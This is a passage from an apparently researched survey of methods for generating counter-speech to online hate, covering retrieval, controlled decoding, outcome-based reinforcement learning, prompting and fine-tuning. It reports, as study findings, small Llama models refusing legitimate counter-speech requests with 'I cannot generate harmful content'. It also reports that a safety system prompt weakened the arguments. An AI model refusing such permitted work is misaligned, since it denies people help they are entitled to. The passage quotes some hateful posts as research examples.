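It's doubtful that the replies became more factual. According to the abstract, RAUCG beats strong baselines on all metrics, but in the paper's results GPS scores higher on factuality (0.552 to 0.544) and informativeness (0.533 to 0.498). ChatGPT assigned both scores without checking any source. The forum comments are also just opinions, and RAUCG's published reply about fat shaming, which calls it "a form of violence", contains no fact or statistic.

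Jiang, Tang and colleagues later revised the paper as *ReZG* (2023), which drops the factuality score and counts informativeness only for replies that oppose the post. On that measure, the system scores 44.5 and GPS scores 25.7. The revision also gives an example of the problem that retrieval is meant to solve. In response to a post that called women "basically childlike", a model trained on replies about women answered that they are strong and independent. The same model trained without those replies politely suggested calling people by their names instead of their gender, which does not address the claim.

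Later systems put retrieved evidence into the prompt of a large model. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) replaces forum and web text with documents from the United Nations and the European Union to reduce the risk of misinformation.

### Changing the tone one word at a time

*CounterGeDi* (Saha, Singh and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose the tone of a reply, which can be more polite, less toxic, or joyful, sad, angry or fearful. The researchers fine-tuned DialoGPT on counter-speech and did not train it further. A second model adjusts DialoGPT's token probabilities during decoding to steer the reply towards the requested tone.

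The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let *x* be a possible next word, *h* the text so far and *a* the desired attribute, such as politeness. Then:

p(x|h, a) = p(x|h) × p(a|h, x) / p(a|h)

The denominator is the same for every candidate word, so it affects only the scaling. Saha and colleagues add an exponent ω that controls how strongly the attribute counts:

new probability of x ∝ p(x|h) × p(a|h, x)^ω

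The first factor comes from DialoGPT. The second is the probability that the text will count as polite if *x* comes next. An ordinary classifier would have to read the text again for each of the thousands of words in the vocabulary. GeDi, the earlier method that Saha and colleagues adapted, instead uses a language model that can predict the next word as if the text were polite or as if it were not. If both versions find the text so far equally likely, and politeness and its absence are equally common, then:

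p(polite|h, x) = p(x|h, polite) / [p(x|h, polite) + p(x|h, not polite)]

Two predictions are enough to score the whole vocabulary. In this invented example, the post is "Migrants steal our jobs" and the reply so far is "I have heard this many times, but the claim is".

| Next word | DialoGPT | If polite | If not polite | p(polite) | New probability, ω = 1 | New probability, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
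| rubbish | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| mistaken | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| lovely | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

For "mistaken" with ω = 1, the product is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The three products add up to 0.38, so the word's adjusted probability is 0.24/0.38 = 0.63. The adjustment replaces a rude word with a civil one that means much the same. It also makes "lovely" more than twice as likely, although calling the claim lovely would ruin the reply. The attribute model can't prevent this because its input is the reply without the post. Only DialoGPT keeps the reply on the subject, and a larger ω reduces its influence.

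The system controls several attributes by multiplying in one such factor for each. Saha and colleagues set ω to 1 for a single attribute and split that total among the factors when they combined two or three. They trained the attribute models on general text, including 1.39 million posts labelled for politeness and about 417,000 labelled for emotion, so the method does not need examples of polite or joyful counter-speech. DialoGPT generates the first ten tokens of every reply without adjustment, to give the attribute models some initial text as input.

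Adjusting the replies raised their automatic politeness score, on a scale of 0 to 7, from 3.91 to 4.54 on CONAN, from 5.24 to 6.05 on Reddit and from 5.14 to 6.11 on Gab. Annotators, who rated 20 sets of replies per corpus for each attribute, also found the adjusted replies more polite on all three corpora. On CONAN, the automatic joy score nearly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.34, but the annotators' joy rating fell from 2.50 to 1.00 out of 5.

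Saha and colleagues report that the replies stayed relevant because BLEU hardly changed, from 12.7 on CONAN without control to between 11.6 and 13.8 with it. BLEU is weak evidence of relevance, and the annotators rated only the attributes, not relevance. In the published example, a post used a slur for disabled people and said that everyone else has privilege. Without control, the system produced the familiar reply that "The R word is highly offensive". When set to express joy, it wished the author fun and cool weather and ended with "keep hydrated npcs". The tone changed as requested but, worryingly, neither reply discusses privilege.

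### Asking for a kind of reply

An intention can shape the argument as well as its tone. In 2023 Gupta and colleagues built a corpus called IntentCONAN, with replies for five intentions: informative, denouncing, questioning, positive and humorous. These closely resemble the kinds of reply that CONAN's annotators had labelled, but here the intention is part of the input, so p(r|c) becomes p(r|c, i), where *i* is the intention. According to a summary in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (Hong, Blanco and colleagues, 2024), Gupta's system, QUARC, learns an internal representation of each intention and combines it with the representation of the post.

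Specifying an intention narrows the range of possible replies but doesn't supply their content. If the intention is to ask a question, "Any evidence?" would fit almost any post. Informative replies also need facts from another source.

### Training for a predicted outcome

Hong and colleagues started from the purpose of counter-speech instead of its wording, and tried to generate replies that lead to better conversations. They defined two outcomes. The first is incivility in everything that follows the reply:

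S = α × U − (1 − α) × C

U is the sum of the square roots of each user's number of uncivil comments, and C is the same sum for civil comments. Because of the square root, one person who posts four insults adds 2 to U, while four people who post one insult each add 4. Hong and colleagues set α to 0.8, so incivility counts four times as much as civility. If three other users add one civil comment each, S is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 when one user posted all four insults, and 2.6 when four users posted one each. The researchers then sorted conversations into low, medium and high incivility.

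The second outcome is whether the person who wrote the hateful post stays away, returns with more hate, or returns without it. Hong and colleagues consider a return without hate the best result because it suggests that the person has changed their behaviour.

Hong and colleagues collected conversations from 39 Reddit forums and trained a classifier for each outcome. The classifiers predict the outcome from only the hateful post and the reply, and they do so poorly. Of the replies that the incivility classifier labelled as leading to low incivility, only 32% had done so, and it found only 27% of the replies that had. The other classifier did best at predicting that the hateful poster would return without hate. Its F1 score, which combines those two kinds of accuracy, was 0.61 for that outcome, but predicting the outcome every time would have scored 0.66. Hong and colleagues argue that the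 classifiers only need to compare replies, and cite earlier work in which such models picked the better of two replies with an F1 of 0.66 to 0.75.

They used the classifiers with Llama2-7b-chat, a chat model, in several ways:

- **Prompting and selection.** The prompt asks for a reply that will lead to low incivility. The model writes up to ten, and the system returns the one with the best predicted outcome.
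- **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on real Reddit replies that had good outcomes. For comparison, other versions train on existing corpora such as CONAN.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes a reply and receives 2 points for predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original model, so that it doesn't drift into odd text that happens to please the classifier.

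When the model was simply asked for counter-speech, the classifier predicted low incivility after 23% of its replies. Asking for civility raised this to 54%, and choosing the best of ten replies raised it to 86%. Reinforcement learning reached 77%. Fine-tuning on replies that had actually led to civil conversations reached only 18%, less than the simple request. The figure for the crowd workers' own replies was 27%.

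These percentages mostly show that the methods can satisfy the classifier, since the same classifier chose or rewarded the replies and then graded them. Two graduate assistants also judged 50 replies from each of three systems, and nearly reversed the order:

| System | Predicted low incivility | Suitable | Relevant | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for civility, best of ten | 86% | 50% | 88% | 54% |
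| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 74% | 76% | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on CONAN | 23% | 80% | 68% | 80% |

Length and format explain part of the difference. The prompted model often wrote essays or letters, one of which began with a title and "Hello fellow Redditors". The replies were relevant but unsuitable for posting under a comment. The assistants' judgments of effectiveness are also guesses, and they initially agreed on only 64% of the replies.

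None of these methods clearly made the replies more specific. Reinforcement learning scored lower on relevance than prompting with selection, and neither can be compared with a baseline because the assistants did not rate replies to the plain request. In one case, training seems to have brought back the old templates. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the crowd workers' Reddit replies and then rewarded predicted civility, its output used only words found in the human replies, and the share of distinct words rounded to zero. This output still scored higher than the human replies on an automatic measure of text quality.

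People may also reward generic replies. Hong and colleagues' good examples from reinforcement learning include a reply that says it is important "to treat everyone with respect and dignity" and asks for meaningful conversation. This reply would fit any insult in the corpus. They list a similar reply, which refuses to discuss anything in "derogatory language", as a bad example because it ignores the post, which was about a video game review.

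More importantly, nobody observed how a real author reacted to any of these replies. Hong and colleagues considered posting them on social media difficult and arguably unethical. The classifiers learned from replies that Reddit users had chosen to write, and a polite reply may often precede a calm conversation because the thread was already calm. If so, adding politeness elsewhere would change little. The classifiers were also not trained on a chat model's essays, so their predictions for such text are especially uncertain. Measuring the effect of a reply requires showing it to people and comparing them with others who did not see it, as separate experiments on social media users have done.

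## 2022 to 2026: from fine-tuning to zero-shot and few-shot prompting

When Jiang and colleagues tested RAUCG in 2023, GPT-2 XL with the prompt "However, I disagree" wrote more pertinent replies than a GPT-2 fine-tuned on counter-speech. By then, other researchers had also begun to prompt models instead of training them.

### Why a prompt can replace a training corpus

Large models are trained on text that already contains many arguments. DialoGPT, for example, was trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, while CONAN has 4,078 original pairs. To predict such text well, a model has to learn the usual objections to claims about migrants or women as well as the grammar. But people also respond to hateful posts with agreement, jokes and insults, so the model needs some indication that the next text should be a civil objection. Fine-tuning provides this by changing the model's parameters, whereas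 a prompt provides it as input and has no effect once it is removed.

The table shows the parts of a short few-shot prompt. The instruction and the two examples are slightly shortened from a prompt by Ashida and Komachi (2022), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Messages Countering Online Hate Speech and Microaggressions*. The label "Post" precedes each post, and "Counterspeech" precedes each reply.

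| Part of the prompt | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Generate counterspeech to the given offensive post. | Names the task |
| First post | Why gays do not try to heal? | Shows what kind of text needs an answer |
| First reply | Contrary to some insinuations, sexual orientation is not like a disease. | Shows that the reply is short and civil, and opposes the post |
| Second post | I'm tired of woman taking part to political debate. | Adds another target group, so that the pattern isn't about one group |
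| Second reply | How many women are represented in political conversations on television? | Shows that a question is also acceptable |
| New post | Migrants steal our jobs. | The post to answer |
| Last label | Counterspeech | Makes a reply the natural continuation |

An invented calculation shows how examples can shift the output while the parameters stay the same. Suppose that hateful posts occur in two kinds of document. In ordinary threads, 30% of the replies oppose the post, and in collections of rebuttals, 90% do. At first the model gives a probability of 10% to the prompt being a collection. An example with an opposing reply is three times as likely in a collection, so each one triples the odds:

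odds of a collection after n examples = (0.1/0.9) × 3ⁿ

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of a collection | Probability that the next reply opposes the post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 96% | 88% |

This is a simplification, since real models have no explicit list of document types. The same reasoning applies to length, tone and vagueness. Five vague examples should make a vague reply more likely, just as training on a corpus of stock phrases did.

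### The first few-shot study

Ashida and Komachi put five pairs in their prompt, one each against antisemitism, homophobia, Islamophobia, misogyny and racism. They drew the pairs at random from the expert replies that Chung and colleagues had collected for their 2021 study of retrieval. They gave the prompt to GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), the openly available GPT-Neo (2.5 billion) and the much larger GPT-3.

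They had also tried a prompt with one example, written as a chat with a friendly AI assistant. Given a post asking why bisexual people can't "just pick a side", GPT-2 produced a row of underscores and GPT-Neo a row of question marks. GPT-3 wrote a fluent paragraph, but it ended by leaving the matter to each person's beliefs.

Ashida and Komachi used greedy search for the smaller models because, even with five examples, nucleus sampling produced replies that contained more invented facts and often agreed with the post. When a post demanded that migrants be sent back, one GPT-2 reply generated with nucleus sampling said that they "should be deported". The greedy reply was "You are a racist", which opposes the post but breaks the NGOs' rule against insults.

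The test covered 306 hateful posts and 42 microaggressions, which are everyday remarks that slight a group, often unintentionally. Three crowd workers rated each reply separately for offensiveness, stance and informativeness. *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* later used an LLM judge to give separate ratings of this kind. GPT-3 produced the most replies that were both inoffensive and opposed to the post, followed by GPT-Neo. For hateful posts, GPT-Neo had the lowest share of replies that met both criteria and were also informative, at 14.7%.

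All three models did worse on microaggressions, and more than half of the replies from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo failed as counter-speech. These posts are harder because the insult is only implied. One post about an attack on a woman said it was "not like she was doing something wrong, like walking around late at night", which suggests that a woman who does walk around at night is partly to blame. GPT-3's reply agreed that the attack was terrible and then objected to blaming the victim. Most raters labelled the reply as agreeing with the post, and most saw nothing offensive in the post. The low ratings are therefore partly due to raters missing the implication.

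The published replies also show how strongly a prompt can shape the output. For a post that called Muslims in London a "plague", GPT-3 generated a question about whether the author wanted people to feel like "second class citizens". Ashida and Komachi present this reply as effective, and the raters found it inoffensive, opposed to the post and informative. But GPT-3 had copied the whole reply word for word from the fifth example in the prompt, which an expert had written about immigrants. In another case, GPT-3 reused only a phrase. The second example in the prompt contains the statement that sexual orientation "is not like a disease", and for the remark about bisexual people GPT-3 generated "Sexual orientation is not like a choice between different types of ice cream". This reply uses the example's form for a new argument that fits the post.

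The raters did not have to check facts. GPT-3 responded to a post saying that children with Down syndrome cannot cope in normal schools by stating that there was "no evidence" for this and that many excel there. Ashida and Komachi found the phrases "no evidence" and "in fact" repeatedly in GPT-3's output, and warn that such phrases can easily introduce misinformation.

### Prompting without examples

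Chat models made examples less necessary because they already follow instructions. In *What Makes Good Counterspeech?* (2023), Zheng, Ross and Magdy compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, both prompted without examples. According to the summary in *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models* (Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie, 2026), ChatGPT's replies were repetitive and generic, while GPT-2 had trouble recognising the hate speech.

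Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, tested GPT-2, DialoGPT and Flan-T5 in three sizes each, along with ChatGPT. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 that Google trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions. One classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be counter-speech, and another estimated its toxicity. These are the scores on Multi-target CONAN, from 0 to 1:

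| Model | Parameters | Counter-speech, smallest to largest version | Toxicity, smallest to largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 117 to 762 million | 0.15 to 0.15 | 0.24 to 0.28 |
| GPT-2 | 117 to 762 million | 0.56 to 0.48 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Flan-T5 | 80 to 750 million | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.18 |
| ChatGPT | – | 0.95 | 0.15 |

ChatGPT's lead is large, but the comparison favours it. Saha and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was an assistant that generates counter-speech, while the other models received only the hateful post, with no indication that they should object to it. DialoGPT answered a post about being "invaded by Muslims" as a Reddit user might, with a reply that began with "lol" and expressed hope that everyone would get the reference.

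Model size had no consistent effect across models and corpora. The abstract reports that toxicity rises by 25% in larger models, but that holds mainly for GPT-2 on three of the four corpora. Flan-T5's toxicity stayed the same on Multi-target CONAN and fell slightly on CONAN and Reddit. Quality did not improve consistently either. Larger versions of DialoGPT overlapped more with the human replies on Reddit and Gab, but GPT-2's counter-speech score fell with size on Multi-target CONAN. All the models with known sizes had fewer than a billion parameters, so these trends are weak evidence about today's models.

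ChatGPT's replies were also harder to read, which is a drawback for text that people will glance at on a phone. Their Flesch score on Multi-target CONAN was 30, while every other model scored above 43 (higher scores mean easier text).

### Asking for a kind of reply

A prompt can also ask for humour, a question or a denunciation. Saha and colleagues did this by supplying the first few words of the reply and letting the model continue. They compared three ways of choosing those words:

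- **Manual.** Two of the researchers read existing replies of each kind and wrote two or three openings, such as "This is funny" for humour.
- **Frequency.** A program took the five most common four-word openings for each kind.
- **Clusters.** A program grouped the replies by meaning and took the first four words of those nearest the centre of each large group.

A classifier then checked whether each reply was of the requested kind. With manual openings, it classed 40% of GPT-2's replies on Multi-target CONAN as denunciations, up from 4%. Openings from clusters raised the share classed as affiliation from 4% to 46%. But with every method, the classifier labelled at most 8% of any model's replies as questions, even though many of the openings were the start of one. This may be partly because every reply had to be at least 40 tokens long, so the models had to keep writing after the question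 mark.

Fixed openings can also push a reply off-topic. ChatGPT's reply to a post saying that women should not vote began "I am a Muslim and in our faith" and went on to discuss Islamic teaching, although the post had not mentioned religion. The opening probably came from replies to anti-Muslim posts. It also presents a machine as a Muslim, which would be deceptive if someone posted the reply unedited.

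*CrowdCounter* combines such requests with fine-tuning. The corpus has about 3,400 replies to 1,325 real posts from Gab, and each crowd worker had to write a particular kind of reply: a warning, a denunciation, an expression of empathy, a joke, a contradiction or a question. The website rejected replies that had five words or fewer, contained grammatical errors, or nearly copied a reply that had already come up more than ten times. These rules seem to have made the replies more varied, as they score 0.85 on a measure of variety in meaning, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 for Qian's crowd-written replies.

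The researchers fine-tuned DialoGPT, Flan-T5 and two Llama chat models on prompts that named the kind of reply, then asked the models for each kind of reply to new posts. A classifier recognised 68% to 92% of the requested questions and 76% to 94% of the warnings, but only about 30% of the jokes. This method produced questions far more reliably than the fixed openings did, although the two results come from different classifiers.

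For some kinds of counter-speech, the result depends on the classifier. When the researchers requested contradictions, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 classified at most 5% of the replies as contradictions, while GPT-4, which could give a reply several labels, found a contradiction in at least 70%. For most kinds, naming the kind in the request brought replies closer to the human references on BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity, but made their language worse. Requests for questions made every model's replies more toxic.

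When the prompt did not specify a kind of counter-speech, Flan-T5 produced more varied and more grammatical replies than the Llama models, which were about 30 times its size, though the Llama models scored higher on BLEURT. Because of limited hardware, the researchers had to run the Llama models with less precise parameters, which may have reduced their performance.

### Corpora as examples and test sets

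Expert corpora remained useful after researchers turned to prompting, but in a different way. In their survey, Bonaldi and colleagues recommend few-shot over zero-shot prompting for counter-speech, and expert corpora can supply the examples this requires. They also recommend specific instructions, because without them models tend to use general strategies such as denouncing.

Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *ParsCN*, used a small corpus this way for Persian. Three native speakers first prepared 600 pairs. They wrote replies to 450 Persian tweets and adapted 150 English pairs, replacing Western stereotypes with ones common in Persian-speaking countries. The researchers then used these pairs to generate replies to 500 new posts:

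1. Using vectors, as GPS does, a program found the ten pairs whose posts were most similar to the new one.
2. People reviewed these ten pairs and selected the most relevant ones for the prompt.
3. The prompt also defined six kinds of reply and asked for one or two lines in Persian, under 50 words.
4. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B each answered 125 of the posts.
5. Annotators checked every reply and edited it where necessary.

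The examples therefore change with every post, whereas Ashida and Komachi used the same five each time. For a post about Afghan migrants, the prompt can include earlier answers on the same topic, which give the model arguments as well as a format.

Two experts rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5:

| Source of the reply | Relevance | Effectiveness | Fluency | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.23 | 4.21 | 4.92 | 4.79 |
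| GPT-4o | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.72 | 4.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.13 | 4.09 | 4.83 | 4.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.15 | 4.01 | 4.50 | 4.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.11 | 3.94 | 4.81 | 4.56 |
| Translated from Multi-target CONAN | 4.03 | 3.76 | 4.76 | 4.51 |

The human replies rank first in every column, but the margins are small and the raters did not always agree. For relevance, one rater gave the human replies the highest average of the six sources and the other gave them the lowest. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity don't make clear whether the experts rated the models' replies before or after editing. If it was after, the scores partly measure the editors' work. They also didn't compare retrieved examples with random ones or with none, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the retrieval helped.

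ParsCN also served as a test set. On 125 of its posts, mBART, a multilingual encoder-decoder model fine-tuned on the English Multi-target CONAN, scored 2.35 for relevance, while the reference replies scored 3.97. PersianMind, a Persian model that the researchers prompted without fine-tuning, also did badly. Both models wrote generic appeals to empathy and peace. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity blame the shortage of Persian training data, but four larger models had just produced good Persian replies from a few examples. Nobody has yet fine-tuned a model on ParsCN to see whether that would help more.

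Models drafted 500 of the 1,100 replies in this corpus, so a test that scores similarity to those replies could favour a model that writes like GPT-4o or Claude.

### What still speaks for fine-tuning

Cost and privacy are reasons to use a small model, though they are often given as reasons to fine-tune one. Muhammad and colleagues point out that large commercial models are expensive and that using them means sending data to another company, which may train on it. An NGO could avoid both problems by running a model on its own computer, whether it fine-tunes that model or only prompts it.

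To find out how small such a model can be, they tested six models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters on a laptop. They compared prompts with no example, one random example and 20 examples, and also fine-tuned each model on about 9,400 pairs from four CONAN corpora. Then 54 people rated replies from the one-example prompt. The table gives the percentage of replies in each category.

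| Model | Relevant and specific | Relevant but generic | Constructive or empathic | Supports the hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 15.9 | 19.3 | 24.4 | 36.7 |
| SmolLM 360M | 8.5 | 27.8 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.8 | 43.0 | 78.2 | 4.4 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 47.8 | 40.0 | 70.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 47.0 | 45.6 | 95.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.1 | 14.8 | 94.1 | 0.7 |

The two smallest models are unsafe for this task, since more than a third of the replies from the 135-million-parameter model supported the hateful post. Nearly all the replies from models with at least two billion parameters were constructive or empathic. Size may not be the only cause of the large difference in specificity between Gemma and the larger Llama. In the published prompts, only the Llama version puts "Debunk the claim" before each post, which directs the model to the claim. The smaller Llama did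 much worse with the same wording, so the wording alone can't be enough to make replies specific.

The raters also agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.23 for relevance). Some labeled the reply "No, it's not okay" to a post that defended abusing women as flawed, others as generic and others as specific.

The Llama models also refused some requests, a problem the older fine-tuned models did not have. They gave answers such as "I cannot generate harmful content". The one-billion-parameter version refused 10.1% of the time and the three-billion-parameter version 4.5%.

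Muhammad and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unnecessary, but their evidence is limited. Nobody rated the fine-tuned replies, the models were trained for only one pass through the data, and the comparison rests on automatic scores. Those scores do show that fine-tuning made the models more alike, probably because they were all imitating the same corpora. With one example in the prompt, the six models' toxicity scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. After fine-tuning, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. Fine-tuning made the better models' replies more hostile and the 135-million-parameter model's replies slightly milder.

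Fine-tuning also reduces the computation needed for each reply, because the model no longer has to process examples every time. At 50 words per pair, 20 example pairs add 1,000 words to every request. This would matter to a platform, but it matters little to an operator who answers a few posts a day.

The case for control is stronger. *CrowdCounter*'s models learned to ask questions on request. An organisation that stores its own model can also be sure that it won't change. This stability matters in research too. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested only open models, twelve in all, as judges because results from closed models may be hard to replicate.

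For languages with little data, the choice between prompting and fine-tuning probably depends on how well large models already write the language. Prompting worked for Persian with 600 pairs to draw on. It can't work where a model can barely write the language, and fine-tuning on translated pairs, as in the Basque experiments, remains the obvious option there.

Published tests lag well behind current models. The commercial models in *ParsCN* were already old when it appeared in 2026, and at least two of the models in *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), a multilingual generation study from September, have only eight or nine billion parameters. No known 2026 test covers counter-speech written by the strongest current models, so the ratings above may well understate what prompting can now do.

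## 2023 to 2026: why chat models still answer in general terms

Chat models write fluent, polite replies, but these often condemn hatred in general without answering the post's claim. *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* includes a typical case. A post begins "This is not the USA. We do not accept immigrants" and says that immigrants should have no rights. The generated reply says "We are a nation built on diversity and founded by immigrants" and calls for respect and unity. Crowd workers gave it 4 stars out of 5 overall. An LLM judge gave it 5 for opposing the post but 1 for specificity, because it contains no argument about the rights of non-citizens. The reply also seems to describe the United States, although the post says it is about a different country.

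Researchers have proposed four causes: safety training, preference training, missing information, and instructions that ask for polite, short replies. Most of the direct evidence comes from old models, namely GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Alpaca, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B (2022 and 2023), and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B (2024).

### Model replies beside human ones

In *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and Alpaca, a small Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions, how to respond to harmful posts. They gave the models no advice on strategy. They then used GPT-4 to label the strategies in each reply, such as giving a counterexample, explaining where a stereotype came from, or denouncing the post in general terms.

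In reply to posts from the forum ChangeMyView, GPT-4 denounced in general terms 55.6% of the time, compared with 32.6% for human comments that had changed the original poster's mind. GPT-4 gave counterexamples in 31.5% of its replies and Alpaca in 11.4%, compared with 43.6% of the human comments. For posts from Multi-target CONAN, 96.9% of GPT-4's replies and 48.3% of the human ones denounced in general terms.

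These figures need some care because GPT-4's replies to the CONAN posts used 4.24 strategies on average, compared with 1.87 in the human replies, so most of GPT-4's denunciations came with other strategies. The labels are also unreliable. Checked against expert labels, GPT-4's detection of general denunciation had an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.44 for always answering "no".

Mun and colleagues also showed crowd workers six short answers to a stereotype and asked which was most convincing. The workers chose general denunciation least often, but they didn't always prefer the most specific answer. Their most frequent choice was the argument that people in every group vary, which would fit almost any stereotype.

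In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, Song and colleagues compared replies from Llama 2 with replies by Reddit users and with Qian's crowd-written ones. Two research assistants rated 100 replies from each source for specificity and tried to tell the generated replies from the human ones. A BERT classifier was also used to tell them apart on a larger set. In the last two columns, 1 is a perfect score and about 0.5 is what guessing would score.

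| Source | Specificity, 1 to 5 | Recognised by people (F1) | Recognised by classifier (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompted | around 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2, prompted, best of several | around 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2, reinforcement learning for a good outcome | median 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on human replies | mostly 3 to 4 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Crowd workers | median 2.5 | – | – |
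| Reddit users | 1 to 5, often 4 or 5 | – | – |

The prompted model's replies were less specific than those of Reddit users but more specific than those of crowd workers, so they only partly support the paper's conclusion that generated counter-speech is less specific than human counter-speech. The assistants mistook some of the workers' stock phrases for machine output. Generated replies were also slightly more polite than human ones (2.37 against 2.14 on an automatic scale from 0 to 7). The prompted replies were long and had recognisable openings such as "It's understandable that", so a reply can be easy to recognise without being generic.

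In *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied offensive Twitter comments on news articles, many of which were biased. They collected 853 comments with human replies and had four models answer the same comments. The table shows the share of each kind of reply among the human and GPT-4 replies, leaving out affiliation and "other".

| Kind of reply | Human | GPT-4 |
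|---|---|---|
| Pointing out contradiction | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Humour | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Hostile language | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| Denouncing | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Facts | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Counter-question | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Warning of consequences | 3.5% | 7.9% |

GPT-4's replies were more courteous than the human ones, but they contained fewer questions and jokes, which usually depend on what the other person wrote. They were also more alike, scoring 0.62 on a measure of variety in meaning, compared with 0.90 for the human replies. Lin and colleagues describe this as 69% less diversity, but 0.62 is 69% of 0.90, so the score is about 31% lower.

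### New sentences with the same content

The small networks of 2019 repeated sentences that were common in their training data, such as requests to stop using a certain word. Chat models usually compose a new sentence each time, but Lin and colleagues found that the default replies were "almost the same" in substance. One asked to "keep our conversation respectful and productive", and another said that "everyone deserves respect and understanding, regardless of gender", but neither answered a claim.

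Random sampling helps less with this kind of repetition. The earlier likelihood argument concerned a single template that is more probable than any other reply. Suppose instead that a model can express "we should respect each other" in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.0005, for a total of 0.5. Sampling will then produce this message half of the time, almost always in a new sentence. Repetition rate would miss much of this because the wording keeps changing.

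Chat models also have stock phrases, so the contrast isn't absolute. Removing common sentences from the training data would suit Qian's corpora, but it would not remove a message that is worded in many different ways.

### Safety training

Developers train chat models to avoid harmful output, and this training might also lead the models to avoid the details of a hateful claim. *Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such guardrails weaken counter-speech.

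The researchers needed a model whose guardrails they could switch on and off, so they chose the 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct v0.1, whose developers report no safety training. They tested it with 113 unsafe requests, such as asking for jokes about minorities, and it gave unsafe answers to 64. They rejected version 0.2 because it gave only 20 unsafe answers. The guardrail was a short system prompt, written by Mistral's developers, telling the model to avoid harmful or negative content and to "promote fairness and positivity".

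The posts came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The researchers selected 227 that contained an argument and broke each into premises and a conclusion. They then asked for replies of at most two sentences that addressed either the whole argument, its hateful part, its weakest part or its implied stereotype. Seventeen volunteers provided 285 sets of ratings. "Cogency" means the number and soundness of the reasons in a reply. For relevance, a reply that would suit any hateful post gets a 2.

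| Part to attack | Cogency with safety prompt | Cogency without | Relevance with safety prompt | Relevance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole post | 2.78 | 3.53 | 3.22 | 3.75 |
| Hateful part | 3.06 | 3.29 | 3.85 | 4.11 |
| Weakest part | 3.03 | 3.22 | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Implied stereotype | 3.27 | 3.48 | 3.71 | 4.03 |

Overall, cogency was rated 3.04 with the safety prompt and 3.38 without it, a statistically significant difference. Ratings of courtesy and suitability hardly changed, so the safety prompt weakened the arguments without visibly improving safety. Cogency fell most, by 0.75, when the model had to choose what to attack, although that comparison rests on only 68 ratings.

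Phrases such as "let's embrace" and "it is important to" were about 1.4 times as common with the safety prompt as without it. When responding to a post claiming that no amount of aid would civilise Black people, the model with the safety prompt called the statement "harmful and unethical" and ended with a call for a just society. Without the prompt, it wrote that science does not support the claim and that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation. The second reply gives a reason, but neither mentions aid.

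Bonaldi and colleagues conclude that attacking a specific part of a post is always better than attacking the whole post, but their figures don't support "always". Without the safety prompt, replies to the whole post were the most cogent. Averaged over the results with and without the prompt, replies to the weakest part were slightly less cogent than replies to the whole post.

The experiment tested four sentences of instructions on a model chosen because it lacked safety training, so it did not test the effect of safety training itself. Bonaldi's thesis accordingly treats guardrails as a factor outside training. The 2024 paper does suggest that training on human feedback may limit models in this task, but it supports this only by mentioning preliminary analyses with other models. Safety training therefore remains a plausible cause that has not been tested directly.

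### Preference training

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a chat model on example answers and then train it on preferences, which are judgments about which of two answers is better. Many methods reward preferred answers and, like the outcome-trained system of Hong and colleagues, add a KL penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The ideal result of this training is:

new p(r|c) ∝ old p(r|c) × exp(reward(c, r) / β)

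Here β is the strength of the penalty. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a small β concentrates probability on the answers with the highest reward, while a large β keeps the model close to its starting version, so it learns less of what people prefer.

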